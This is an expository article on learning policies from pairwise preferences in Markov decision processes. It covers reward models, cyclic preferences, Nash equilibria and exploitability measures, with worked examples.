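# Learning policies from pairwise preferences in Markov decision processes: Nash equilibria and exploitability

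## Policies, comparisons and two-player games

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from comparisons instead of scores. A judge, usually a person but sometimes a model standing in for one, picks the better of two attempts at the same task. The most common approach infers a hidden score that would explain the judge's choices, then trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to score highly. Another approach skips the score and treats the task as a game between two policies, in which each policy's payoff is the share of comparisons it wins. The solution of that game is an equilibrium policy, one that no other policy beats more than half the time. Exploitability measures how far a given policy falls short of this equilibrium.

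### Tasks, policies and trajectories

The standard model of a task that unfolds over several steps is the Markov decision process. In its finite-horizon form it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a horizon. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the horizon H is the number of steps in one episode. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. Running it for one episode produces a trajectory ξ, the full sequence of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory is the product of everything that had to happen along the way:

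Pr(ξ | π) = ρ(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

Here ρ is the distribution of starting states. The policy controls only the π factors, and the environment fixes the rest.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy's expected return is the total reward per episode, averaged over the policy's trajectories. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Expected return places every policy on one numerical scale, so the best policy is one with the highest expected return. Without the reward function, the states, actions and transitions remain, but there is no longer a scale for ranking policies.

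Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, distinguish Markov policies, which use only the current state, from general policies, which may use the whole history of the episode. The distinction matters more with preferences than with rewards, because a judge who sees a complete trajectory may care about how its beginning and end fit together. The best action at a late step can then depend on what happened early in the episode.

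A language model fits this frame in two ways. In the coarser one, the prompt is the starting state, the complete answer is a single action, and the episode then ends, so H = 1. According to Lambert, this is the usual setup in language-model training because the answer does not determine the next prompt. In the finer one, each action is a token, the word or word fragment that the model produces at one step. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the transition appends the new token. Both views describe the same policy, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but only the finer one lets a learning algorithm work on individual steps. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) also covers conversations of several turns, where the user's replies count as part of the transition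 rule because the model cannot control them.

### Comparisons in place of scores

Writing a good reward function is often the hard part of a task. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, name autonomous driving, healthcare and robotics as areas where a reward function may be unavailable or difficult to design. A badly designed one can reward a policy for something other than the intended task, which is known as reward hacking.

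Asking people for scores avoids the design problem, but many qualities have no natural unit. Yue, Broder and colleagues gave the taste of food and the quality of search results as examples in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009). People struggle to put a number on either, but they can reliably say that one dish tastes better than another. A search engine can collect such judgements without asking, by mixing the results of two ranking methods on one page and observing which method's results get more clicks.

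Comparisons are also practical for language models because, as Lambert notes, both human and AI judges can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, ratings and written critiques as other kinds of feedback, but developers typically fit rewards to comparisons. Even when labellers use a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", developers often reduce the answer to a single bit before training.

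The one-bit result of a comparison carries less information than scores would, since two scores determine the result but can't be recovered from it. Comparisons are also biased, for example toward longer answers and flattery.

What the judge sees also matters. Lang and colleagues argue for comparing whole conversations instead of single turns. A chatbot that asks the user for more details may look worse at first than one that answers at once, and only the rest of the conversation shows whether the question was worth asking.

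A preference function P gives the probability P(x ≻ y) that the judge prefers trajectory x to trajectory y, with P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ x) = 1 for any two trajectories. If the judge is a person drawn at random from a population, a value of 0.6 may just mean that 60% of people prefer x. Averaging over trajectories extends the definition to policies. The win rate P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers a trajectory sampled from π to one sampled independently from π′.

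### A task with three endings

A small task can show most of what can happen. At the start, a policy chooses between "stop" and "go". "Stop" ends the episode in outcome A, and "go" leads to a second state, where "left" ends in outcome B and "right" ends in outcome C. The probability of "stop" at the start and the probability of "left" in the second state therefore together specify any Markov policy. A policy that sets both to one half ends in A half the time and in B and C a quarter of the time each.

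The judge cares only about the ending. The table gives the probability that the judge prefers the row's ending to the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Whichever ending a policy settles on, another ending beats it.

### Fitting a reward and maximising it

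The usual way to learn from comparisons begins with an assumption about where they come from. In the Bradley-Terry model each option has a score r, and

P(x ≻ y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a model of noisy choice. The judge perceives each option's true score plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking an option is exactly the logistic function σ of its lead.

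Training then takes two steps. First, developers fit a reward model, typically a neural network, to a set of comparisons by maximum likelihood. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The formula depends only on differences between scores, so the data cannot determine their overall level.

Second, they train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy μ, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from μ is the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)), where x is the prompt. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on answers that are unlikely under μ. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus τ times this divergence, and the best policy has a simple form:

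π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

The policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The policy barely changes when τ is large, and concentrates on the answers with the highest reward as τ shrinks.

This route turns an unfamiliar problem into ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues prove that the conversion adds little or no overhead when an underlying reward generates the comparisons. They assume that the function linking scores to probabilities is known, and show that even if there are only two candidates for that function, it can be impossible to tell which policy is optimal.

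The deeper problem is the assumption that scores exist at all, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes as a strong restriction on the structure of preferences. The assumption fails in the task with three endings. Since A usually beats B and B usually beats C, a reward would need r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C). It follows that r(A) > r(C), but the judge's preference for C over A requires the opposite. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) make the same argument with their own cycle in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Cycles are ruled out by any model in which the higher score wins more than half the time, whether or not it uses the logistic function.

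Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain. A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 7 to 3, so the model predicts that A beats C at odds of 21 to 1, or about 95% of the time. A actually beats C 40% of the time.

A fitting procedure will return scores anyway. If each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood puts A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A beats C about 63% of the time, and a policy that maximises this reward, with no KL penalty, always chooses "stop". If the data contain no comparisons of A with B, the fit matches the other two pairs perfectly and puts B first, although A beats B nine times out of ten. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, raise this dependence on the data as a general objection to reward models. A model of P(x ≻ y) takes both options as input, so it doesn't have to place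 them on a common scale.

How much this matters depends on whether real preferences form cycles. There is evidence that they do, particularly when one preference function combines many people's judgements. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) observe in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that the best option is much less obvious once cycles are possible. Game theory offers one way to define it.

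### Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium

A two-player game gives each player a set of actions and a payoff for every combination of the two players' choices. The game is constant-sum if the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, rock-paper-scissors is constant-sum when a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, because the payoffs always sum to 1.

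A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as playing rock half the time and paper half the time. A best response to an opponent's strategy is a strategy with the highest possible expected payoff against it. At least one best response is always a single action, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of its actions' payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them. Against the half-rock, half-paper player, the best response is paper, with an expected payoff of 3/4.

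In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action a third of the time. Always playing the same action can't be an equilibrium strategy, because every action loses to another. The task with three endings is similar, but its equilibrium policy mixes all three endings with unequal probabilities.

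John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that equilibria exist in constant-sum games with finitely many actions. Write M(p, q) for the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies p and q. Then

max over p of min over q of M(p, q) = min over q of max over p of M(p, q).

On the left, the first player commits to a mixture and the opponent replies to it. On the right, the opponent commits first. The order does not matter with mixtures, although it does with single actions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, whoever reveals their action first loses. Both sides equal the value of the game. If p attains the maximum on the left and q attains the minimum on the right, then p and q form a Nash equilibrium.

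The theorem does not give a way to find an equilibrium, and many algorithms that find one rely on no-regret learning in repeated play. An algorithm's regret is the total payoff that the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the total that the algorithm earned. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the opponent does.

### Origins

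The game-based approach grew out of dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Yue and colleagues introduced the version with a fixed list of options in 2009, assuming that the options had a consistent order from best to worst. In the same year, Yue and Joachims applied the idea to search engines in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues dropped the assumption of a consistent order and proposed as the goal a randomised policy that beats or ties every other. They called it the von Neumann winner, though social choice theorists had studied the same idea since the 1960s. Several papers from 2020 onwards studied learning from comparisons in Markov decision processes, but they relied on a hidden reward or on other structure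 in the preferences. In 2022 Chen and colleagues made the weaker assumption that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with posing the problem as a search for a Nash equilibrium. But Wang and colleagues themselves point out that the 2022 assumption always holds once policies may randomise, and that finding such a policy is then the same as finding a Nash equilibrium. In December 2023 Munos and colleagues brought the game to language models under the name Nash learning from human feedback. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) takes up the same game in a study of risk-sensitive players.

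## How comparisons of trajectories define a game between two policies

The judge compares trajectories, but the players in the preference game choose policies. The win rate connects the two. Written out in full, it is

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ Pr(ξ | π) × Pr(ξ′ | π′) × P(ξ ≻ ξ′), summed over all pairs ξ, ξ′.

For example, in the task with three endings, a policy that tosses a fair coin in each state has a win rate of 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.425 against a policy that always stops.

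When tasks begin with a prompt, both policies respond to the same prompt, and the win rate also averages over prompts. If a policy can treat each prompt separately, each prompt is a separate game, which is why Lang and colleagues leave the prompt out of most of their formulas. In a restricted class of policies, such as decision trees, a policy's response to one prompt can constrain its responses to others. Dudík and colleagues handle this case by treating each whole policy as an action. Their game is a huge table with one row and one column per policy, and each entry records how the row's policy fares against the column's.

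A player may also randomise over whole policies. Suppose that at the start of each episode it draws π₁ with probability w and π₂ otherwise, then follows the chosen policy to the end. Its win rate against π′ is w × P(π₁ ≻ π′) + (1 − w) × P(π₂ ≻ π′). The payoff is therefore linear in the mixture weights, as von Neumann's minimax theorem requires. A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so the theorem applies to mixtures of them. For infinite classes of policies, Swamy and colleagues use a more general theorem by Maurice Sion.

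### The value of the game

The two probabilities for any pair of trajectories sum to 1, and so do their averages. So P(π ≻ π′) + P(π′ ≻ π) = 1 for any two policies, and every policy has a win rate of 1/2 against itself. Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate makes the game antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the players only flips the sign of the payoff.

It follows that the value of the game is 1/2. Write v for the value:

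v = max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Replacing P(π ≻ π′) with 1 − P(π′ ≻ π) gives

v = 1 − (min over π of max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π)).

The expression in brackets also equals v by the minimax theorem, so v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2.

Let π\* be a policy that attains the maximum. Its win rate is at least 1/2 against every policy, so no policy wins more than half the time against π\*. Since π\* wins exactly half the time against itself, it is a best response to itself, and the pair (π\*, π\*) is a Nash equilibrium.

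Swamy and colleagues prove this another way. If (p, q) is an equilibrium, antisymmetry implies that (q, p) is one too. Equilibrium strategies in constant-sum games are interchangeable, so (p, p) and (q, q) are also equilibria. So if a learning algorithm finds an equilibrium with two different policies, it can return either one.

Both proofs require only that the two probabilities for each pair sum to 1, so the preferences need not be consistent and the judge need not be right. A judge who favours whichever trajectory comes first would break that condition, but presenting the pair in random order restores it. In one of their experiments, Lang and colleagues use a language model as the judge and instruct it in the prompt not to let the order of the two conversations affect its answer.

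### Solving the task with three endings

In the task with three endings, a policy's win rates depend only on its probabilities a, b and c of reaching A, B and C. An equilibrium policy must reach all three endings with positive probability. Suppose a policy never ends in C. If it sometimes ends in B, a policy that always ends in A beats it. Otherwise it always ends in A, and a policy that always ends in C beats it. The same argument works for the other two endings because the preferences form a cycle.

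Each ending must also win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy. By the definition of equilibrium, no ending can win more often than that. The policy's win rate against itself is 1/2, and this is a weighted average of the three endings' win rates, so if one ending won less than half the time, another would have to win more.

This gives three equations. Call the amount by which a win probability exceeds 1/2 its margin. A beats B by a margin of 0.4, B beats C by 0.2, and C beats A by 0.1. For each ending, what it gains against the ending it beats must cancel what it loses against the ending that beats it:

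- For A, 0.4b = 0.1c.
- For B, 0.2c = 0.4a.
- For C, 0.1a = 0.2b.

So a = 2b and c = 4b, which gives equilibrium probabilities of 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C. In any three-way cycle, each ending's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Swamy and colleagues give an example in which the first option beats the second 70% of the time, the second always beats the third, and the third always beats the first. The margins are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the rule gives the three options probabilities of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, which match the equilibrium they report.

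C gets the most weight even though it has the narrowest win in the cycle, because it is the only ending that beats A. A gains a lot against B and loses little against C, so it takes a lot of C to keep "always stop" from being a winning reply.

To reach these endings with the required probabilities, the policy must choose "stop" with probability 2/7 and "go" with probability 5/7. After "go", it must go left with probability (1/7) ÷ (5/7) = 1/5. The table shows this check for each ending.

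| Opponent's ending | Opponent's win rate against the equilibrium policy |
|---|---|
| A | 2/7 × 0.5 + 1/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.4 = 1/2 |
| B | 2/7 × 0.1 + 1/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.7 = 1/2 |
| C | 2/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.3 + 4/7 × 0.5 = 1/2 |

Any other policy reaches some mixture of these endings, so its win rate is an average of the three numbers in the table and is also exactly one half.

### Two copies of one process

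So far, each policy has been a single choice in the game. Wang and colleagues include the individual steps of an episode by describing the game as a special kind of Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several players. In each state of a Markov game, every player picks an action, and the next state depends on all of their actions.

Wang and colleagues take two copies of the original process and give one to each player. The state of the game is a pair (s, s′), with one state from each copy. If the players choose actions a and a′, the probability of moving to the pair (t, t′) is

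p(t | s, a) × p(t′ | s′, a′).

Because the probability is a product, neither player can affect what happens in the other's copy of the MDP. The players interact only through the final payoff, P(ξ ≻ ξ′), which depends on both trajectories.

Wang and colleagues also have to restrict each player to the states and actions of its own copy, because players in a Markov game normally see the whole state, which here would include the opponent's progress. Each player's policies are then exactly those of the original process, so both players' strategies in any equilibrium of this game are equilibrium policies for the original task. The restricted game is a special case of a partially observable Markov game, in which players see only part of the state, so Wang and colleagues can adapt existing learning algorithms to it.

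In an ordinary Markov game, such as chess, both players act in one shared state and can respond to each other's moves. Responding this way would considerably change the game in the task with three endings, because each player could see the other's first action before taking its second.

If both players go, each does better by turning left, whatever the other does. Against B, B wins 50% of the time and C wins 30%. Against C, B wins 70% and C wins 50%. If one player stops and the other goes, the player who goes sees that its opponent ended in A, so it turns right and wins 60% of the time. Going is therefore better than stopping, whichever first move the opponent makes. In equilibrium both players go and then turn left, so every episode ends with B against B.

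But when the judge compares trajectories that the policies produced separately, a policy that always ends in B loses nine times out of ten to one that always stops. The players in the sighted game could ignore this threat only because they could see a stop and respond to it, which a policy cannot do when it produces its trajectory alone.

The example also shows why working backwards from the last step fails. In an ordinary Markov game, one can solve the final states first, because each is a separate small game. Here, the equilibrium policy goes left in the second state only a fifth of the time, because its opponent may have stopped. Working backwards would compare only the two endings available in that state and always go left, since B beats C 70% of the time. Lang and colleagues point out that, in general, a good choice in a given state must do well against opponents that started from the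 beginning and may never visit that state.

### What the judge compares

The two-copies construction doesn't specify which parts of the trajectories affect the payoff. In the simplest case, the judge compares only the final states. In Wang and colleagues' example, a robot cleans a kitchen and is judged on the state of the kitchen afterwards. The task with three endings also works this way. Final-state preferences can form cycles, but they can't distinguish two routes to the same result, such as a fast clean and a slow one that leave the kitchen in the same state.

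Preferences over whole trajectories are more general, because they can depend on anything that happens during the episode. Swamy and colleagues construct a preference for trajectories that earn as much reward as possible while keeping the reward in the last quarter of the episode below a limit. Someone who saw only the final state couldn't tell whether the reward had stayed below the limit, unless the state included a record of past rewards.

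The difference between final-state and trajectory preferences depends on what the state contains. Lang and colleagues formally use final-state preferences, but in their dialogue tasks the state is the whole conversation so far, so comparing final states means comparing complete conversations.

In a third version, the judge compares the two players' situations at every step. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, define the payoff as the sum

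P((s₁, a₁) ≻ (s′₁, a′₁)) + … + P((s_H, a_H) ≻ (s′_H, a′_H)).

At each step h, the judge compares the two players' state-action pairs. A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. Given the shared prompt, the two copies still run independently, but the payoff now depends on both at every step instead of only at the end. The two players' payoffs sum to H, so the value is H/2, and the earlier proof again gives a symmetric equilibrium.

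Step-by-step preferences can form cycles at any step and can directly reward a good start. Wu and colleagues argue that when two conversations are similar overall, the one with better early turns should get more credit. They also expect judgements on each step to help a model learn which parts of its reasoning were wrong.

If the state does not record what happened earlier, no term in the sum can depend on how an early action fits with a late one. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the state contains the earlier conversation, so the last term compares the complete conversations, but the earlier terms also count. Suppose one conversation is certain to win the comparisons after the first and second turns, but certain to lose the comparison after the third and final turn. It earns 2 points and the other earns 1, even though the judge prefers the other conversation when both are complete. Researchers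 disagree about whether judging each step is a good idea.

### When a policy needs memory

A Markov policy, which here may depend on the step number as well as the current state, is enough when the judge compares only final states.

For any policy that uses memory, or any mixture of policies, there is a Markov policy with the same win rate against every opponent. In each state at each step, the Markov policy takes each action with the same probability as the original policy does, averaged over the episodes that reach that state at that step. At the first step, both policies take each action equally often in each state, so they reach the states of the second step equally often. The same holds at every later step, so they reach every final state with the same probability and therefore have the same win rate. Wang and colleagues use this method to turn a mixture into a single Markov policy,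 by running the mixture for many episodes and counting its actions.

Converting a mixture of policies into a single policy requires averaging their actions at each state over only the episodes that reach that state. The equilibrium of the task with three endings is also a mixture of three deterministic policies: "stop" with weight 2/7, "go, then left" with weight 1/7 and "go, then right" with weight 4/7. Among episodes that reach the second state, one in five goes left, as it should. The policy that always stops never reaches the second state but still assigns an action to it. If that action is "left", a plain average of the three policies goes left there with probability 2/7 + 1/7 = 3/7. The averaged policy then ends in B too often, and always stopping beats it about 58% of the time.

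Markov policies are also enough for step-by-step comparisons. The payoff then depends only on each policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state at each step, and the Markov policy built above has the same occupancy measure as the policy it replaces. When both players start from the same random prompt, the policy must also be able to condition on that prompt. In Wu and colleagues' setting it can, because the state contains the prompt.

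Suppose instead that the judge compares whole trajectories. An episode consists of two successive choices from {a, b, c}, and the first choice does not affect the next state, so a Markov policy cannot make its second choice depend on its first. The judge always prefers aa to bb, bb to cc, and cc to aa. The judge also prefers any of these matched pairs to any mismatched pair, such as ab, and is indifferent between mismatched pairs.

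No Markov policy is unbeaten here. Let pₐ, p_b and p_c be a policy's probabilities for the first choice, and qₐ, q_b and q_c those for the second. The choices are independent, so the probability of a matched pair is

m = pₐqₐ + p_b q_b + p_c q_c.

Now consider an opponent that plays aa, bb or cc with probability 1/3 each. It always beats a mismatched pair. Against any particular matched pair it wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and meets the same pair a third of the time, which makes a win rate of 1/2. Overall it wins

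(1 − m) × 1 + m × 1/2 = 1 − m/2.

If m is less than 1, this is more than half, so at least one of aa, bb and cc must win more than half the time. A Markov policy can always play that pair. If m equals 1, the policy always plays the same matched pair, because its two choices are independent, and the pair before it in the cycle beats it every time. Every Markov policy therefore loses to some other Markov policy. For example, a policy that chooses evenly among the three letters at both steps produces a matched pair a third of the time, and a policy that always plays aa beats it in five comparisons out of six.

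The task is easy for a policy with memory. A policy that picks its first letter at random and then repeats it plays aa, bb and cc with probability 1/3 each. It ties with every matched pair and beats every mismatched one, so no policy beats it.

The player can also get the same behaviour by drawing one of three Markov policies, "always a", "always b" or "always c", at the start of each episode and following it to the end. None of the three uses memory, but the player has to remember which one it drew. Averaging their action probabilities state by state loses that information and produces the policy that chooses evenly among a, b and c at both steps. Weighting the average by how often each policy reaches a state gives the same result, because all three reach the second state every time.

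The existence proof fails for Markov policies in this task because the win rate contains products such as pₐqₐ. It is therefore no longer linear, and the minimax theorem does not apply. If one player commits to a Markov policy first, the other can always reply with a policy whose win rate is above 1/2.

Game theorists call this problem imperfect recall. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of a player who has forgotten whether she went left or right earlier. A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random, while a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent if players remember everything they have seen and done. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) explains that the equivalence fails under imperfect recall because a mixed strategy coordinates a player's actions across decisions,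 which requires memory.

Without that coordination there may be no equilibrium. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gives a finite game with no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) describes another, similar to the task with two letters, in which a player makes a decision, forgets it, and decides again just before kicking a ball. The same paper shows that a player's expected payoff is a polynomial with one variable for each decision point.

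However, randomising separately at each decision can earn more than drawing a whole policy at random. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* includes a problem about an absent-minded taxi driver who can't tell two junctions apart. If the driver continues with probability x at each junction, the expected payoff is x² + 4x(1 − x). Always continuing earns 1 and never continuing earns 0, so no random draw between those two plans can earn more than 1, but continuing with probability 2/3 at each junction earns 4/3. The same situation can arise in a Markov decision process if an episode can return to a state and the policy can't depend on the step number.

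When preferences compare whole trajectories, the general remedy is to let the policy use the full history. Any mixture of policies then corresponds to a single policy that, after each history, chooses each action as often as the mixture does. In the task with two letters, if the first step produced an a, the combined policy chooses a again, because only "always a" could have produced the first one.

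Swamy and colleagues claim that a mixture can be reduced to a single policy in any convex class, meaning one that contains the averages of its members. The task with two letters shows that convexity isn't enough if the averaging is done state by state. Averaging Markov policies this way gives another Markov policy, but no Markov policy reproduces the even mixture of aa, bb and cc. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for their algorithm avoids this problem because it covers policies that depend on the full history.

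A policy that uses the full history may need a very large table of action probabilities. With S states and A actions, there can be as many as S × (S × A)^(h−1) histories by step h, and the table would need an entry for each. A language model that conditions on all the preceding text already has the history in its state, so in this sense a Markov policy loses nothing. But Lang and colleagues also describe agents that call external tools and carry forward only a summary of the results. If the summary omits something that the judge will consider, the agent may face the same problem as the player who has forgotten the first letter.

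## Exploitability: measuring how easily a policy can be beaten

Training rarely produces an exact equilibrium policy, so researchers need a way to tell how close a policy has come. The exploitability of a policy π is the best response's win rate against it, minus 1/2:

e(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − 1/2.

Exploitability is between 0 and 1/2. It can't be negative because a copy of π wins half the time against π, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy. It also gives π's minimum win rate. For example, a policy with an exploitability of 0.1 wins at least 40% of comparisons against any opponent.

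### Finding the best response

A best response is easier to find than an equilibrium, because only one policy has to change. Once π is fixed, every trajectory ξ has a definite probability of beating it:

R(ξ) = Σ Pr(ξ′ | π) × P(ξ ≻ ξ′), summed over all ξ′.

R is a trajectory's win rate against π, so its average over the trajectories of another policy π′ is P(π′ ≻ π). Finding the best response to π is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with R as the reward at the end of the episode.

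In other games too, fixing the other players' policies leaves the remaining player with a single-agent problem, generally one with hidden information, as D'Amico-Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Easy as ABCs*. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that treating an opponent as part of the environment is correct only while its policy stays fixed. If the opponent is also learning, the problem changes during training. The preference game is simpler than most because the opponent affects only the reward.

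Working backwards from the last step finds a best response, although it fails to find the equilibrium of the task with three endings. Take the policy that tosses a fair coin in each state, which ends in A half the time and in B and C a quarter of the time each. Against this policy, A wins 57.5% of the time, B 35% and C 50%. In the second state, the better action is "right", which is worth 0.5. At the start, "stop" is worth 0.575 and "go" is worth 0.5, so the best response is to stop. The exploitability of the coin-tossing policy is 0.075.

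The table gives the same calculation for other policies. Each middle column shows the win rate of an opponent that always reaches that ending.

| Policy | A | B | C | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Always B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Each ending a third of the time | 0.6 | 0.433 | 0.467 | 0.1 |
| Fair coin in each state | 0.575 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
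| Equilibrium policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Randomising doesn't help by itself. A policy that reaches the three endings equally often is exactly as exploitable as one that always stops.

The table also shows that the result of a single matchup is a poor guide to exploitability. "Always B" beats "always C" 70% of the time but is twice as exploitable. The equilibrium policy never beats any opponent more than half the time, so ranking policies by their wins against weak opponents could easily place it below "always A", which beats "always B" 90% of the time.

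In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in Leduc poker, a small variant of poker. They trained one player with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and matched it against a player very close to equilibrium. The near-equilibrium player won by an average of 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response could have won. The trained player was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its actions at random, which the match result alone could not have shown.

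### Duality gap, approximate equilibrium and regret

Papers use several related measures, and the same name can refer to quantities that differ by a factor of two. The duality gap applies to a pair of policies, one for each player. It is the most that an opponent could win against the second policy, minus the least that the first policy could be held to:

max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π₂) − min over π′ of P(π₁ ≻ π′).

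Because the two win rates in any match sum to 1, the subtracted term equals 1/2 − e(π₁). The duality gap is therefore e(π₁) + e(π₂), which is twice the exploitability when both players use the same policy.

Timbers and colleagues call this sum NashConv and divide it by the number of players to get exploitability. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2021) calls the sum itself exploitability. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines a "dual gap" for a single policy as 1/2 minus its lowest payoff against any opponent. Without regularisation, this gap equals e(π), not 2e(π).

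The scale of the preferences can add another factor of two. Some papers, including that of Swamy and colleagues, score a preference from −1 to 1, which replaces P with 2P − 1 and so doubles every advantage. The table shows the results for the policy "always B". Where a measure needs a pair of policies, both players use "always B".

| Measure | Value for "always B" |
|---|---|
| Exploitability, preferences from 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
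| Lee and colleagues' dual gap, no regularisation | 0.4 |
| Duality gap, NashConv, or Abe and Kaneko's exploitability | 0.8 |
| Exploitability, preferences from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Duality gap, preferences from −1 to 1 | 1.6 |

*The Power of Exploiter* (2021) defines an ε-approximate Nash policy as one whose payoff against its best response is within ε of the value of the game. The preference game has value 1/2, so a policy is ε-approximate Nash exactly when its exploitability is at most ε.

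Regret measures a whole training run, and there are two versions of it. Suppose a learner plays policies π₁ to π_T against copies of themselves. The learner earns 1/2 in every round, so its ordinary regret per round is

max over π′ of the average of P(π′ ≻ π_t), minus 1/2.

This is the exploitability of the mixture that draws one of the T policies at random. Best-response regret, which Lee and colleagues call max-regret, instead sums the exploitability of each policy, so a different opponent can exploit each one.

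Suppose a learner rotates through "always A", "always B" and "always C". The average exploitability of these policies is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.23, but their mixture has an exploitability of only 0.1. A mixture can never be more exploitable than its members are on average, because a single opponent must play against all of them, while each member's exploitability is measured against its own best opponent. Low best-response regret therefore guarantees a mixture with low exploitability. Low ordinary regret does too, but the individual policies, including the last one, may still be easy to beat.

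### The cost of regularisation

Many algorithms solve a regularised game instead of the original one, partly because this helps the final policy converge. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy μ, so the payoff of π against π′ becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ).

The game is still symmetric with value 1/2, but its equilibrium is generally different. A policy that is unbeatable with the penalties may lose to an opponent that ignores them.

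The possible loss has a simple upper limit. Suppose that π is within ε of equilibrium in the regularised game, meaning that no opponent π′ earns more than 1/2 + ε against it:

P(π′ ≻ π) − τ KL(π′‖μ) + τ KL(π‖μ) ≤ 1/2 + ε.

Rearranging, and then dropping the term −τ KL(π‖μ), which is never positive, gives

P(π′ ≻ π) − 1/2 ≤ ε + τ KL(π′‖μ).

It remains to limit the opponent's divergence. Let p be the smallest probability that μ gives to any outcome. Since π′(y) is at most 1 and μ(y) is at least p,

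KL(π′‖μ) = Σ π′(y) log(π′(y)/μ(y)) ≤ Σ π′(y) log(1/μ(y)) ≤ log(1/p).

This holds for every opponent, including the best response, so

e(π) ≤ ε + τ log(1/p).

If the environment is random, the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of a trajectory's probability under π′ to its probability under μ, so p is the smallest product of μ's action probabilities along any trajectory. If μ never produces some outcome, p is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

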